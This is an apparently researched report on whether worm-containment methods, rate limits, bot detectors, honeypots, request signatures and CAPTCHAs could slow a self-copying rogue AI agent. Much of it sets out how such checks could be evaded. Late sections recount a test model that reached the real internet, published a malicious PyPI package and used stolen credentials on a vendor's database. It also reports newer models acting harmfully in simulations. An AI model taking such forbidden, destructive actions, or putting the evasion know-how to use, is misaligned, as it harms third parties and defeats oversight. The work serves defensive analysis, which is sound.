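### Reaction time and coverage

*Internet Quarantine* (Moore, Shannon and colleagues, 2003) examines how quickly and how widely defenders would have to act to contain a worm. It simulates a worm like Code Red, with 360,000 vulnerable machines and each infected machine trying ten random addresses a second. Because there are about 4.3 billion possible addresses, each copy of the worm needed about 20 minutes on average to hit a vulnerable machine.

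In an ideal case where every machine on the internet took part, blocking each infected address within 20 minutes of infection kept the worm to at most 1% of its targets over 24 hours. With a slower response, it would eventually reach all of them. The growth model gives the same threshold, because an outbreak cannot sustain itself if defenders cut off copies, on average, before they make another.

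Content filtering gave defenders two hours, because one description of the worm's traffic was enough to block every copy at once. For a worm that tried 100 addresses a second, defenders had three minutes with address blocking and 18 minutes with content filtering to keep infections to 10%. The advantage of content filtering depends on the copies producing recognisable traffic. Against agents whose methods vary as much as Palisade's, defenders might have to block each machine separately, within the shorter time that address blocking allows.

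Moore and colleagues then dropped the assumption that every network took part. When three-quarters of customer networks filtered the worm's traffic after two hours, it still reached more than a quarter of vulnerable machines within a day. Filtering by the 40 best-connected internet providers kept it below 5%, because most traffic between other networks passes through them. When the top 100 providers filtered traffic, they covered 99.7% of the paths between networks, but the faster worm still reached at least 18% of its targets through the remaining paths, however quickly the providers reacted.

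The study also estimated that installing Williamson's throttle on every machine could slow a worm by up to ten times, though the number of infections would still grow exponentially. AI replicators already copy themselves far more slowly than Slammer did, so defenders may not need to react within minutes. Incomplete coverage is still a problem, especially for household devices spread over thousands of providers.

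### Counting failures instead of contacts

A scanning worm tries random addresses, and most of its connections fail because no machine answers at most of them. Ordinary programs usually contact machines that answer. Schechter, Jung and Berger (2004), in *Fast Detection of Scanning Worm Infections*, built a statistical test on this difference. They assumed that an ordinary machine succeeds in 70% of its first attempts to contact a new address, and a scanner in 10%. Under these assumptions, a scanner's first attempts fail three times as often as an ordinary machine's and succeed one-seventh as often.

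The detector keeps a score for each machine, which it triples after a failed connection and divides by seven after a successful one. It raises an alarm when the score reaches 19,800, a threshold set to catch 99% of scanners with very few false alarms. Ten failures in a row are enough, since 3^10 is about 59,000. The score never drops below one, so a long run of successful connections before the infection does not delay the alarm.

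A connection attempt can take a few seconds to fail, and a fast worm could make thousands more in that time. Schechter and colleagues therefore added a credit-based rate limit. Each machine starts with ten credits, loses one for every first contact and gains two whenever a contact succeeds. A scanner soon runs out of credits, but a machine whose contacts mostly succeed can make new ones faster.

They compared this system with the virus throttle on recorded traffic from a medium-sized internet provider, which included 12 infected machines. The new system found 11 of them and the throttle found five. The throttle was slightly quicker against a fast worm, Code Red II, stopping it after six or seven contacts, while the new system took ten. But the throttle let two slower scanners make 102 and 526 contacts, and the new system caught both after ten. The throttle also needlessly slowed more than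 a tenth of all machines, while the new system did this to none.

The new detector raised more alarms that were not caused by worms. Of its 34 alarms, 17 came from file-sharing programs and six were plainly false. Three of those six were caused by web browsing during what seems to have been a network outage. Schechter and colleagues proposed letting a user lift a mistaken quarantine by solving a CAPTCHA, but an AI agent that can solve CAPTCHAs could lift its own quarantine.

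Weaver and colleagues designed a similar detector for network hardware. It could stop a scanning machine after fewer than ten attempts. They also simulated detectors that became more sensitive as others on the same network blocked more machines. This greatly reduced the share of machines that a worm infected once it had begun to spread. But a few false alarms could make every detector more sensitive, which could cause more false alarms and eventually shut down much of the network.

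All these detectors rely on a program guessing addresses. Palisade's agents already knew which machines to contact, and Schechter and colleagues say their detector would probably miss a worm that did.

### Slow and selective activity

A limit loose enough for ordinary users also lets a slow program spread. Weaver and colleagues describe an organisation with 65,536 addresses, 256 of them vulnerable, and a worm that makes half its attempts inside the organisation. At one attempt per second, the number of infected machines doubles about every eight and a half minutes. At one attempt per minute, it doubles about every eight and a half hours, which gives people time to notice and respond. Weaver and colleagues therefore consider the throttle's usual setting of one new contact per second far too permissive.

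An AI agent might not need to slow down at all to stay within a rate limit. In the 53-minute illustration, each copy makes another every 76 minutes on average. A limit of one new contact per second would allow it more than 4,500 contacts in that time. That is too few for random guessing, which takes about 12,000 attempts to hit one vulnerable machine at Code Red's density. The limit would therefore hold each randomly guessing copy to one success about every three hours, and a limit of one contact per minute would stretch this to eight days. An agent that chose its targets with any care would need far fewer attempts, so even the stricter limit would barely slow it.

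Counting over days instead of seconds is a poor way to catch slow activity, because internet addresses change hands too often. Moore and colleagues saw two million addresses spreading Code Red over two weeks in August 2001, but only about 143,000 were active in the busiest ten minutes. They concluded that addresses are not an accurate measure of a worm's spread over periods longer than 24 hours. An agent that uses many addresses at once also gets a separate allowance for each, which is one reason residential proxies matter so much.

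Ordinary agent software already stays within rate limits for innocent reasons. *HiveMind* (2026) describes a scheduler for people who run many agents on one account. The scheduler reads the remaining allowance that the hosting company reports with each answer and, by default, pauses the agents when less than a tenth is left. A rate limit would still cap the speed of a rogue agent with similar software, but the agent would rarely exceed the limit, so defenders could not rely on refused requests to detect it.

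*AIRTBench* (2025) tested language models on hacking challenges, using a server that limited their requests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet hit the limit in 16.4% of its attempts and still had the highest success rate, 46.9%. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4.5 hit it in about a third of their attempts and also did well, while two Llama models rarely hit it and did worse. More active models probably hit limits more often and also solve more challenges, so this comparison cannot show how much the limits hindered any of them. Still, models now well over a year old could often finish a task despite the limits.

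## Can websites recognise an AI agent?

Websites can often recognise that a visitor is a program, but they rarely learn who, if anyone, is running it. In 2026, two research teams distinguished AI agents from people almost perfectly on websites they had built for the tests. The detection products that real websites use did much worse in independent tests. A rogue agent would also be hard to identify because so many other visitors are now automated, including some that websites want as customers.

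### How bot management scores a visit

A bot management service usually uses a machine-learning model, trained on earlier traffic, to score how likely a visitor is to be a bot based on clues about the visit. If the score is inconclusive, the visitor may have to solve a CAPTCHA.

A website sees a visitor's IP address before anything else. The address shows whose network the visitor is using, and so whether the request comes from a data centre, where few people browse. Reputation lists add reports of past abuse. But an agent running on someone's own computer has the same address as that person. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) tested six AI agents on a set of test websites. Agents running on the researchers' laptops benefited from the good reputation of a university network, while a reputation service could identify the addresses of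 some cloud agents as a data centre's.

Reputation lists also have large gaps. For *FP-Inconsistent* (2024), Venugopalan, Wang and colleagues bought visits to a test website from 20 sellers of fake traffic. About 83% of the requests came from networks on public block lists, but a list of individual bad addresses covered only 16%. Blocking whole networks would catch more bots but also shut out real people who share those networks.

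Websites can also check the visitor's connection. Before an encrypted page loads, the visitor's software sends a message listing the encryption options it supports. The contents and order of the list vary between programs, so websites can use the message as a fingerprint. This can expose a simple script that identifies itself as a browser, but an agent operating an ordinary copy of Chrome sends Chrome's usual message. Fayolle and colleagues found that agents on a laptop often had the same connection fingerprint as a person using that laptop, while most of the cloud-based agents had distinctive ones.

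Once the page has loaded, it can run a small program that reads the browser's settings, such as screen size, fonts and time zone. Older automation tools often leave a telltale marker in the browser. Contradictory settings are another clue, because they suggest that someone has altered one of them. Fayolle and colleagues found that "stealth" modes often made agents easier to detect by creating such contradictions. An agent that works inside a person's everyday browser shows that person's real settings, which weakens this clue too.

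Even in an ordinary browser, an agent may be recognisable by its behaviour. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) compared seven AI agents with 56 students who booked flights, shopped and posted on a forum on a test site. The students moved the pointer in continuous paths, while the agents' pointers jumped straight to whatever they clicked. The students also typed more slowly and much less evenly. But collecting this evidence takes time and requires the visitor to do something on the page. A program that loads one page and leaves provides very little of it, and one that uses a site's API has no pointer to track.

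A content delivery network can also compare visits across the sites it protects and detect when the same unusual fingerprint appears on thousands of them within an hour. Cloudflare (2025), the largest such company in the studies discussed here, reported handling more than 129 million requests a second at peak for millions of websites and other web properties. This comparison works best when the copies of an agent share a rare feature. If they use ordinary browsers, their fingerprints also match those of many people. An agent that mainly breaks into servers might rarely visit the protected sites.

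### Independent tests of the products in use

Venugopalan and colleagues ran two commercial detectors on their test site in late 2023. DataDome advertised 99% accuracy but missed 45% of the 507,080 bot requests, and BotD advertised 99.5% but missed 53%. DataDome missed under 3% of one bot seller's traffic and 97% of another's, so the average depends heavily on which bots a site attracts. (The paper's abstract swaps the 45% and 53% rates, but its figures for each seller support the order given here.)

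This was a hard test because the sellers promised traffic that would pass as human. The bots also did not need to do anything on the page, which left the detectors little behaviour to analyse. The results predate today's AI agents, and the products have presumably changed since, but the test is still a good reason not to rely on a vendor's own accuracy figure.

*Detecting Bot Detection* (Gundelach, Mühlhauser and Herrmann, 2026) tested bots that were much easier to detect on the front pages of 10,000 popular sites. The bots were automated browsers that connected from a data centre and made no effort to hide. When the browser was Chromium (the open-source basis of Chrome) running without a visible window, 15% of the sites refused the visit and 56% loaded normally. Most of the remaining visits failed for technical reasons. Only about 7% of sites refused each of three other browser set-ups.

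Many more sites looked for bots than turned them away. Of the 7,944 sites whose scripts the team could examine, 46% checked for signs of automation. Some of these sites may only want the information for their statistics, or may save their stricter checks for login and payment pages, which the team did not visit. Much of the blocking was also fairly shallow, with about three-quarters of the extra refusals for windowless Chromium depending only on the browser's own labels identifying it as automated.

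The 7% and 15% figures roughly measure how often popular sites stop an undisguised bot. Every visitor in the study was automated, so it has no false-alarm rate for people. Osmonbekov (2026), in the Fortune article *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right*, wrongly presents the figures as the rate at which detectors misfire on real traffic.

A site's hosting company mattered more than its popularity. Across a million popular domains, Cloudflare's network accounted for 40% of the address records that Gundelach and colleagues could match to an owner. Among the 10,000 sites they visited, 37% of those on Cloudflare refused at least one of the four browser set-ups, compared with 16% of those on Amazon's network. Cloudflare turns on some bot detection by default, even for non-paying customers, while Amazon's customers have to choose and pay for it. An agent would therefore meet very uneven defences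 across the web.

The two tests with AI agents used free or widely available defences. Fayolle and colleagues set up nine sites protected by various combinations of blocking rules, CAPTCHAs, computational puzzles and Cloudflare's free tools. Two of the six agents got into all nine, although one did so with only one of the two models tested. Cloudflare's free bot protection let in even simple scripts that identified themselves as scripts, apparently because it acted only on requests from known data centres. It might therefore also let in a rogue agent running on a hijacked office computer.

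Wang and colleagues turned on Cloudflare's free controls against AI bots and sent their seven agents to the site again. Cloudflare fully blocked only Manus, probably because Manus identifies itself. The other six finished their tasks. Neither team tested the paid bot management that large companies buy, which may well work better.

### What a purpose-built detector can do

Researchers have had far more success with detectors trained on the agents they wanted to find. Fayolle and colleagues trained one to classify each visit as coming from a person or from a particular tool. They repeated the training with different clues.

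| Clues available to the detector | Visits it classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Address only | 60% |
| Connection fingerprint only | 45% |
| Address and connection | 81% |
| Browser fingerprint only | 93% |
| All of these together | 99% |

A website can collect all these clues from a single visit, without watching how the visitor behaves. But the human visits came from just two of the team's laptops, both running Linux. The 99% figure is good evidence that the agents differed from one another and from those laptops. Visitors to a public website use a much wider range of computers, so the detector would probably be less accurate there.

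Wang and colleagues had more varied human data, because the students used their own computers. Browser fingerprints worked less well in this study, with an F1 score of 0.82. The F1 score combines missed cases and wrong labels, and a perfect detector scores 1. Three of the agents had the same fingerprint when they ran on the same Mac, so the detector could not distinguish them. A detector using behaviour alone scored 0.999, and one using both behaviour and fingerprints made no errors.

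Those scores came from tasks that the detector had been trained on. When the team trained it on two of the tasks and tested it on the third, it scored between 0.63 and 0.80 using behaviour alone. Adding browser fingerprints brought this back up to between 0.93 and 0.97. The combined detector also needed about a minute of activity to approach its best performance, during which an agent can take many actions.

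Both detectors choose from a fixed list of known agents. A rogue agent might use unlisted software, which the detector would have to assign to the wrong class. Wang and colleagues think some differences between agents and people may carry over to agents they did not study. Pointer movement seems the best candidate, since all seven agents lacked it. Wang and colleagues also expect agents to become more humanlike, which would weaken these signals. Fayolle and colleagues saw several tools change during their four-month study, so any such detector would need regular retraining.

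### Decoys for AI attackers

A honeypot is a decoy computer with no legitimate users. Anyone who tries to get in is suspicious, so defenders don't have to separate attackers from customers. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2024) describes decoys that Palisade Research put on the internet to find out how many attackers were AI agents. The decoys had ten addresses in various countries and offered SSH, a common service for logging in to a computer remotely.

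To tell AI agents from ordinary attack scripts, the team planted instructions in the text the decoys displayed, which a language model may follow but a script would ignore. A person could follow them too, so the team also measured response times. In its own trials, AI agents typically replied within 1.7 seconds, while people needed several seconds to read and type. The team classified visitors who followed the instructions as potential agents, and those who also responded quickly as confirmed agents.

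In about three months, the decoys recorded 8,130,731 attempts and eight potential agents. *Hunting for AI Hackers*, a post from slightly earlier in the project, listed seven potential agents and one more as confirmed. By December 2025, Palisade Research's public dashboard, *LLM Agent Honeypot*, showed 16,629,593 interactions, 14 potential agents and three confirmed ones, or about one confirmed agent for every 5.5 million interactions.

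The true number was probably higher. The method misses any agent that ignores planted instructions, and developers have been training models to ignore them. It could also mistake a slow agent for a person. Reworr and Volkov judged one visitor probably human because it often took more than ten seconds between commands. An agent running on cheap household devices, like those in Anthropic's experiments, might be just as slow. The dashboard figures are also a year old and cover only attackers who came across a few SSH servers.

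*Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) uses decoys to learn more from each visitor. The decoys offer something an attacker would want, such as login details, but only after the visitor fills in a form or writes a short explanation. Models differ in their wording and the details they include, so the text is evidence of which model wrote it. The decoys also reveal something about the harness, the software that connects the model to its tools.

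With 15 candidate models, the system named the right one about 90% of the time. In a separate experiment with four harnesses, it was right in 92% of runs. When the team told agents to give a false name, the agents' writing still helped to identify the model. This supports Bollinger and colleagues' suggestion that copies of an agent might share recognisable habits, though the evidence so far comes from controlled experiments.

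Such a system could help defenders see that attacks on different targets came from copies of the same replicator. A match would be much weaker evidence if the replicator used a popular open-weight model and a popular harness, since unrelated attackers would use them too. Pasquini and colleagues also say that their method identifies what is attacking but not who is behind it.

### One rogue session in a million

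Even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when its target is rare. Suppose one session in a million belongs to a rogue agent, and a detector catches 99% of rogue sessions but wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. In a million sessions, it will probably catch the rogue one, but it will also flag about 1,000 innocent ones.

More generally, if p is the share of sessions that are rogue, s the share of those that the detector catches and f its false-alarm rate, the chance that a flagged session is really rogue is

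sp / (sp + f(1 − p)).

With the numbers above, this comes to about 0.1%. Catching every rogue session instead of 99% of them would hardly change the result. Reducing false alarms would change it much more, as the table shows for the same one-in-a-million case.

| False-alarm rate | Innocent sessions flagged for each rogue one caught |
|---|---|
| 3.16%, measured by Venugopalan and colleagues for their own improved method | about 32,000 |
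| 0.1%, as in the illustration | about 1,000 |
| 0.01%, as advertised by DataDome | about 100 |
| 0.0001% | about 1 |

How much false alarms matter depends on how the website responds to a flagged session. A CAPTCHA delays an innocent visitor by only a few seconds, so a site can tolerate many false alarms. Human investigation is far more expensive, and on a site with 100 million sessions a day, investigators would have to examine 100,000 false alarms daily to find about 99 rogue sessions.

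A follow-up check would help. If it were as accurate as the original detector and made its mistakes independently, only about one innocent session per million would fail both, and a session that failed both would have a roughly even chance of being rogue. But the mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because someone with an unusual browser or a shared address may well fail both checks.

A flag is also more likely to be correct as a replicator spreads. If rogue sessions rose from one per million to 1,000 per million, about half of the flagged sessions would be rogue. That increase would take ten doublings, or about a month at the three-day doubling time used earlier for household devices. Websites would therefore find the agent easiest to notice after it had become common.

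### When automated visitors are customers

Many automated visitors are neither rogue nor flagged by mistake, the only two cases the example has covered so far. Cloudflare attributed 57.5% of web page requests in June 2026 to bots, according to Osmonbekov. Thales (2026), which also sells bot protection, put automated traffic at 53% of the total in 2025, classing 40 percentage points of that as bad bots and 13 as benign. Imperva's *Bad Bot Report 2026* (2026), the web page for the same study, puts the previous year's share at 51%.

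The two companies get different totals partly because each can observe only its own customers' traffic. Requests are also a poor measure of the number of visitors. In IBM's *The web's top user?*, the AI engineer Sandi Besen points out that one question to a research agent can set off about 20 searches. Vendors count any agent they mistake for a person as human traffic, so these figures cannot be used to estimate how many agents escape detection.

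HUMAN Security, another vendor, reported that traffic from AI agents that click links and fill in forms grew by 7,851% in a year. *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web*, a summary of the same research, notes that it remained a tiny percentage of all traffic. More than 95% of the AI-driven traffic, which also includes traffic from programs that gather training data, involved shopping, media or travel sites.

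Those businesses have good reason to let agents in. Rudy Yang, an analyst at the research firm Pitchbook, told Osmonbekov that no business owner would want to be cut off from a new group of customers. Fayolle and colleagues give the example of an agent that books a train ticket for its user. A railway company might welcome that agent but still want to block a program that copies its whole timetable.

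This undermines the usual approach of treating automation as the warning sign. If half of the million sessions in the illustration were automated and a detector recognised them all without error, it would produce 500,000 alerts, only one of which would concern a rogue agent.

### What a signature proves

Some companies are now trying to separate welcome agents from the rest by having them identify themselves in a way that is hard to fake. The best-known scheme is Web Bot Auth. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic Architecture* (Meunier, 2025) set out the idea at Cloudflare. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) develops it as a joint Cloudflare and Google draft for a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards.

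The operator of an agent creates a pair of linked keys, keeps one private and publishes the other at a standard web address. The agent's software signs part of each request with the private key and says where to find the public key. The website fetches the public key and uses it to check the signature. Only someone with the private key can produce a valid signature, whereas any program can copy the name that an older-style bot gives.

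A valid signature proves which key holder sent the request, but not that the agent is well behaved, that its user is honest or that anybody is supervising it. If a rogue agent were still running inside a commercial product that signs requests automatically, its requests might carry valid signatures. The website would at least know which company to contact, and could refuse all requests signed with that key in the meantime.

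IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), another draft, describes a file in which an operator states an agent's identity, purpose and expected rate of requests. A website could then notice if the agent made far more requests than declared. Because operators write these declarations themselves and could misstate them, the check is most useful for catching accidents and stolen keys.

A site can learn almost nothing from a missing signature, because people don't sign their requests and agents don't have to. Wang and colleagues list four of the seven agents in their study, including OpenAI's Atlas and Perplexity's Comet, as not signing. A rogue agent could also leave its requests unsigned, and the site would then have to use fingerprints and behaviour to work out whether it was automated.

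Signatures would become more useful if nearly all legitimate agents adopted them. In the illustration, if 99% of the 500,000 automated sessions carried valid signatures, a site could set those aside and look at the remaining 5,000. This would work only if the site could still recognise the unsigned agents as automated and the rogue agent had no valid signature.

### Recognising an agent that nobody controls

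A rogue agent and a customer's shopping assistant could use the same model, browser and harness. They differ in whether somebody can stop them, and nothing in a web request shows that. A website can notice harmful conduct, such as an attempted break-in or a burst of new accounts, and it would respond the same way whoever was responsible.

In September 2026, after a report that thousands of AI agents had used an abandoned German wiki as a message board, volunteers searched the web for the agents' odd names and repeated phrases. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that they traced likely activity to at least 14 websites. Many of the finds were only a handful of posts, and much of the activity lacked independent confirmation. The volunteers could read what the agents had written, but on most of the new sites they could not tell who was running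 the agents.

Websites do not have the records needed to answer that question. A company that hosts a model can search its logs for the text an agent posted and find the account that produced it. A cloud company can look up who rented the machine at a given address. Websites can help by keeping the time, address and any signature of a suspicious visit, and passing them to a company that can match them to a customer. For an agent that had copied itself and its model weights onto hijacked computers, there would be no such customer, and the address would lead only to the owner of an infected machine.

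## Do CAPTCHAs stop AI agents?

CAPTCHAs can delay an AI agent for hours, but they do not reliably stop it. In a June 2026 benchmark, the best model answered 90% of the puzzles correctly, but every model passed fewer than half when the test also checked its clicks and drags. The most direct evidence is a long session on the real internet in which an Anthropic model struggled with CAPTCHAs for much of the time but still published malicious software.

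### What each kind of CAPTCHA tests

Early CAPTCHAs showed distorted letters for the visitor to type. Their designers chose a problem that programs could not yet solve, so the test was bound to weaken as AI improved. Many sites moved to image tests, in which visitors pick out every picture that contains, say, a bus. In newer puzzles, visitors drag a piece into a gap, click icons in a given order or put scrambled tiles back in place.

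Some sites show a puzzle only to visitors with doubtful bot management scores, so most visitors see none. This is easier on people, but it works only as well as the scoring.

Proof of work sets a task for the visitor's computer instead of the visitor. The site sends a random string, and the browser has to find a number that, when combined with the string, gives a scrambled output (a hash) starting with k binary zeros. The only known method is guessing, which takes about 2^k tries on average, while the site can check the answer with one calculation. With k = 20, a browser that makes a million guesses a second needs about one second on average.

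That second of computing is a significant burden for a spammer who sends a million requests, since it adds up to more than 11 days. It barely affects an agent opening one account, because running a language model takes far more computing. Proof of work therefore discourages bulk abuse but isn't designed to distinguish people from programs.

An AI model that can pick the right picture from a still image may fail a live CAPTCHA, because an agent also has to find the puzzle on the page, work its controls accurately and finish before it expires. The CAPTCHA provider typically ties each challenge to one browser session and sets a time limit, and it may consider the visitor's IP address and movements as well as the answer. If the visitor passes, the browser receives a short-lived code to send with the form, and the website confirms the code with the provider.

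### Programs overtook people on the older puzzles

By 2023, programs were better than people at some common CAPTCHAs. For *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (2023), Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues had 1,400 people solve 14,000 CAPTCHAs and compared the results with published figures for programs. People took about 9 to 15 seconds to read distorted text and were right 50% to 84% of the time. Programs took less than a second and almost never failed. On the picture grids of Google's reCAPTCHA, programs were about as fast and accurate as people.

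Each of those programs could handle only the kind of puzzle it was built for, so a site could regain some protection by switching to another kind. A general-purpose model that can view a screen and operate a browser may be able to attempt an unfamiliar kind of puzzle, which would make switching less effective.

### Benchmarks since 2025

General-purpose models started well behind people. *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025) tested them on 20 types of modern puzzle in a browser. People solved 93.3%, and every model did much worse. One solved only 5% and was the most expensive to test, at $94.60. *CaptchaMind* (May 2026) reported that the best agents still solved around 40% of this benchmark, and introduced 16,000 artificial puzzles for training models. *CaptchaAgent* (October 2026) reached 46.8% with a Google model from 2025, which suggests that some of the progress came from better software around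 an old model.

*HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on ten types of puzzle. It is more useful here because it varies the conditions. In the basic version, a model sees a clean page and only has to submit the right answer. Other versions surround the puzzle with distracting content or make the puzzle itself harder. In a further version, a correct answer counts only if the model's actions support it. For example, the software checks that the model interacted with the page, that its drags look plausible and that every change to the puzzle results from a move the puzzle allows.

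| Model | Right answer on a clean page | Cluttered page | Harder puzzles | Actions also checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 79% | 62% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% | 66% | 24% | 45% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70% | 70% | 37% | 26% |
| Grok 4 | 58% | 49% | 9% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35% | 26% | 6% | 5% |

The other three models, all from Chinese companies, averaged between 9% and 20% on clean pages.

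Distorted text gave almost no protection. Four of the eight models transcribed it perfectly, and another was right 98% of the time. Clicking small icons in the correct order was much harder, and even Opus 4.6 succeeded in only 56% of attempts. Song and colleagues found that the weakest models misread the puzzle, while middling ones often identified the right target but missed it slightly when clicking or dragging. The strongest failed mainly when they had to keep track of a sequence or of a puzzle that changed as they worked on it.

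The last two columns cover fewer puzzle types than the first, but this explains little of the drop. On the eight types for which the team checked actions, Opus 4.6 answered 88% of the puzzles correctly but passed the full check only 24% of the time. It restored scrambled tiles correctly in 97% of attempts on the clean page but never passed the stricter version.

This is good evidence that finding the answer and completing the check are separate abilities. It is weaker evidence about real websites, because Song and colleagues wrote the rules themselves and did not try to reproduce a commercial provider's full bot detection. Some failures may also come from the software that moves the pointer rather than from the model. For example, the pointer jumps that Wang and colleagues saw in their agents would presumably break a rule about plausible dragging, but developers could change how the pointer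 moves without improving the model.

In *VIPER Strike* (2026), ten people each tried 100 visual reasoning puzzles from each of four commercial services. Average accuracy by service ranged from 87.6% to 95.4%, and average time from 6.6 to 7.8 seconds. Opus 4.6's 90% on clean pages is within the human accuracy range, though the comparison is rough because Song and colleagues' benchmark uses different puzzles. A site that checked only the answer would have trouble setting a puzzle that stopped this model but let most people through.

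A low pass rate doesn't stop a visitor who can keep trying. If each attempt were independent, a model that passed 24% of the time would get through within three attempts 56% of the time and within ten attempts 93% of the time. Limiting everyone to three attempts would shut out only about one person in 500, even at the lowest human accuracy in *VIPER Strike*. What a site does after a failure may therefore matter as much as how hard the puzzle is. In practice, attempts are unlikely to be independent, since a model that misunderstands a puzzle once may well misunderstand it again, as roughly happened in the case below.

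### Mythos 5 and the Python package index

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) disclosed that, during a test, Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public index from which most Python programmers install software. In September, Anthropic published a much longer assessment and released the transcript.

The test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic ran it without the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks, to measure what the model could do. A misconfiguration had left a route to the internet open, although the instructions said there was no internet access. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the firm that built the exercise, knew about the open route.

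Mythos 5 read a document saying that an employee of the fictional company would install a certain Python package, and planned to publish a malicious one. To do that, it needed a PyPI account, which required an email address. Anthropic numbers the model's actions from 0 to 1,881.

| Actions | What the model did |
|---|---|
| 30 | Reached the real internet |
| 60–69 | Decided to publish a malicious package |
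| 85–300 | Tried many email providers |
| 300–560 | Looked for a phone number to register with, and briefly for money to pay for one |
| 1,395–1,450 | Published the package, which real machines installed |
| 1,456–1,560 | Collected login details and used them on a real company's systems |
| 1,685–1,881 | Worked on a second malicious package until the session timed out |

CAPTCHAs got in the way more than once. *AI agents hate CAPTCHA, too* (Capelouto, 2026) describes one on PyPI's registration page. *AI Models Can Crack Everything But CAPTCHAs* (Dellinger, 2026) describes others that the data scientist Colin Fraser found in the transcript. In one puzzle, Mythos 5 had to choose the shape that did not match the rest. It went over the same images repeatedly, expressing doubt about each conclusion, until the challenge expired and it had to start again. At another point, it did not detect that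 the CAPTCHA had opened in a new window. It also spent about half an hour on CAPTCHAs for an email address it had already created.

In an informal remark on social media, Fraser estimated that CAPTCHAs took up about 95% of the 1,022-page transcript. That is very unlikely to be right as a share of the model's actions, because only about 70% of them fell between the first attempts to get an email address and the publication of the package, and those include the search for a phone number and money. The figure is more plausible as a share of the text, since the model wrote at length about each image. Even if the true share were half that, CAPTCHAs would fill hundreds of pages.

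CAPTCHAs probably caused a large part of the delay between Mythos 5's first email attempts and its published package, though nobody has published the total time lost to them. Anthropic says the runs in these incidents each lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours. If each action took about the same time, that stretch took between 7 and 24 hours.

PyPI's security systems automatically removed the package about an hour after it appeared. By then, 15 outside systems had installed and run it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security vendors, which routinely install new packages in isolated environments to check them for malware. One vendor's scanner leaked its login details to Mythos 5, which used them to get into the vendor's live database. That vendor is the only victim Anthropic describes in this incident, but the harm could have been much worse if ordinary users had installed the package.

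### A delay that nobody used

The CAPTCHAs slowed Mythos 5 by hours but did not stop it. A delay helps defenders only if someone uses the time, but Anthropic found this incident in late July, while searching its old transcripts. Customers don't normally fail puzzle after puzzle for hours when opening an account. A provider would get much more out of the same CAPTCHA if it investigated such applicants instead of only showing them another puzzle. However, attempts spread across many email providers look less alarming to each one.

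The missing phone number was a firmer obstacle. Mythos 5 looked for a free number, then tried several ways of getting money to buy one, and failed at all of them. An agent may be able to solve a CAPTCHA by itself, even if it takes many attempts, but it has to get a phone number from somebody else. Only some email providers required a number, though, and the model ended up registering with one that didn't and that PyPI accepted. The strength of PyPI's sign-up check therefore depended partly on the weakest email provider it allowed. People can also be paid to supply phone numbers and solve CAPTCHAs, which weakens both checks alike.

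One case cannot show how often CAPTCHAs fail, and the search that found this one was biased toward failures. Anthropic looked through about 141,000 transcripts, and later 481 million, for signs that a model had reached real systems. An agent that gave up at a sign-up page would have done no damage and would not appear among the incidents, so CAPTCHAs may have stopped many agents without anyone recording it.

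The bot protection also gave Mythos 5 evidence that it was on the real internet. At action 81, the model noted that the protection on PyPI's registration page "smells like the REAL internet". In its next step, it reasoned that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be an actual attack and not acceptable. It then concluded that the internet it had reached was probably simulated, and carried on. A model that weighed the evidence better might have stopped before uploading the package.

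The effect of a similar delay on a self-copying agent depends on how often the agent needs an account. In the faster illustration used earlier, each copy makes another every 76 minutes on average. If every new copy first had to spend seven hours opening an account, copying would take more than six times as long, and defenders would have those seven hours to remove each copy. If only the first copy needed an account and the others could share it, the outbreak would start seven hours late and then grow as fast as before.

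An agent that breaks into computers may never encounter a CAPTCHA. Neither Palisade's agents nor the Toronto worm had to pass one, because they took over machines instead of renting them. CAPTCHAs matter most for agents that sign up for cloud servers, email addresses or access to a hosted model. The sign-up page is one of the few places where a defender can delay these agents.

### Would a newer model lose as much time?

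CAPTCHAs probably don't stop AI agents, although the public evidence is thin. In *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?*, security expert Schneier (2026) compared the Mythos 5 transcript with unofficial reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had solved all 48 levels of *I'm Not a Robot*, a browser game made of increasingly absurd CAPTCHAs. He found it hard to know what to believe. The two reports could both be true, because a game doesn't need to block visitors with suspicious IP addresses. Finishing it therefore shows little about how a model would do on a live sign-up page that does block them.

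Some of the game's levels are hard for people too. One reader of Schneier's post, who had worked in biology and genomics, got stuck on the fourth level because they couldn't work out what the game counted as a vegetable. If GPT-6 Astra did finish the game, making puzzles stranger or harder is no longer a promising way to tell people from the best models.

Mythos 5's mistakes also suggest that the delay will shrink. It missed a new window, let a challenge expire and did not notice that it had already succeeded. AI companies have good reason to correct these failures to keep track of a task, because they would also spoil a travel booking or a spreadsheet. Its habit of doubting its own answers may be harder to correct. *An AI CAPTCHA solver talked itself out of the right answer* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a solver that lost 20 points by overruling a correct answer from a simple script. Weaker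 models accepted the script's answer and avoided the loss. More reasoning can evidently make a model slower and less accurate on a puzzle that needs only a quick look.

Anthropic has tested newer models in a simulated version of the Mythos 5 scenario, but it measured whether they would do harm, not how quickly they passed CAPTCHAs. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 behaved comparably badly in roughly 30%. All of these models first said they thought they were in a simulation. This time they were right, so the results may not carry over to the real internet. A newer Claude model might well be less inclined to attempt such an upload but quicker to complete it. Only the greater speed would matter if a rogue agent ran on a model that someone had trained to ignore limits on harmful behavior.

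### What CAPTCHAs cost people

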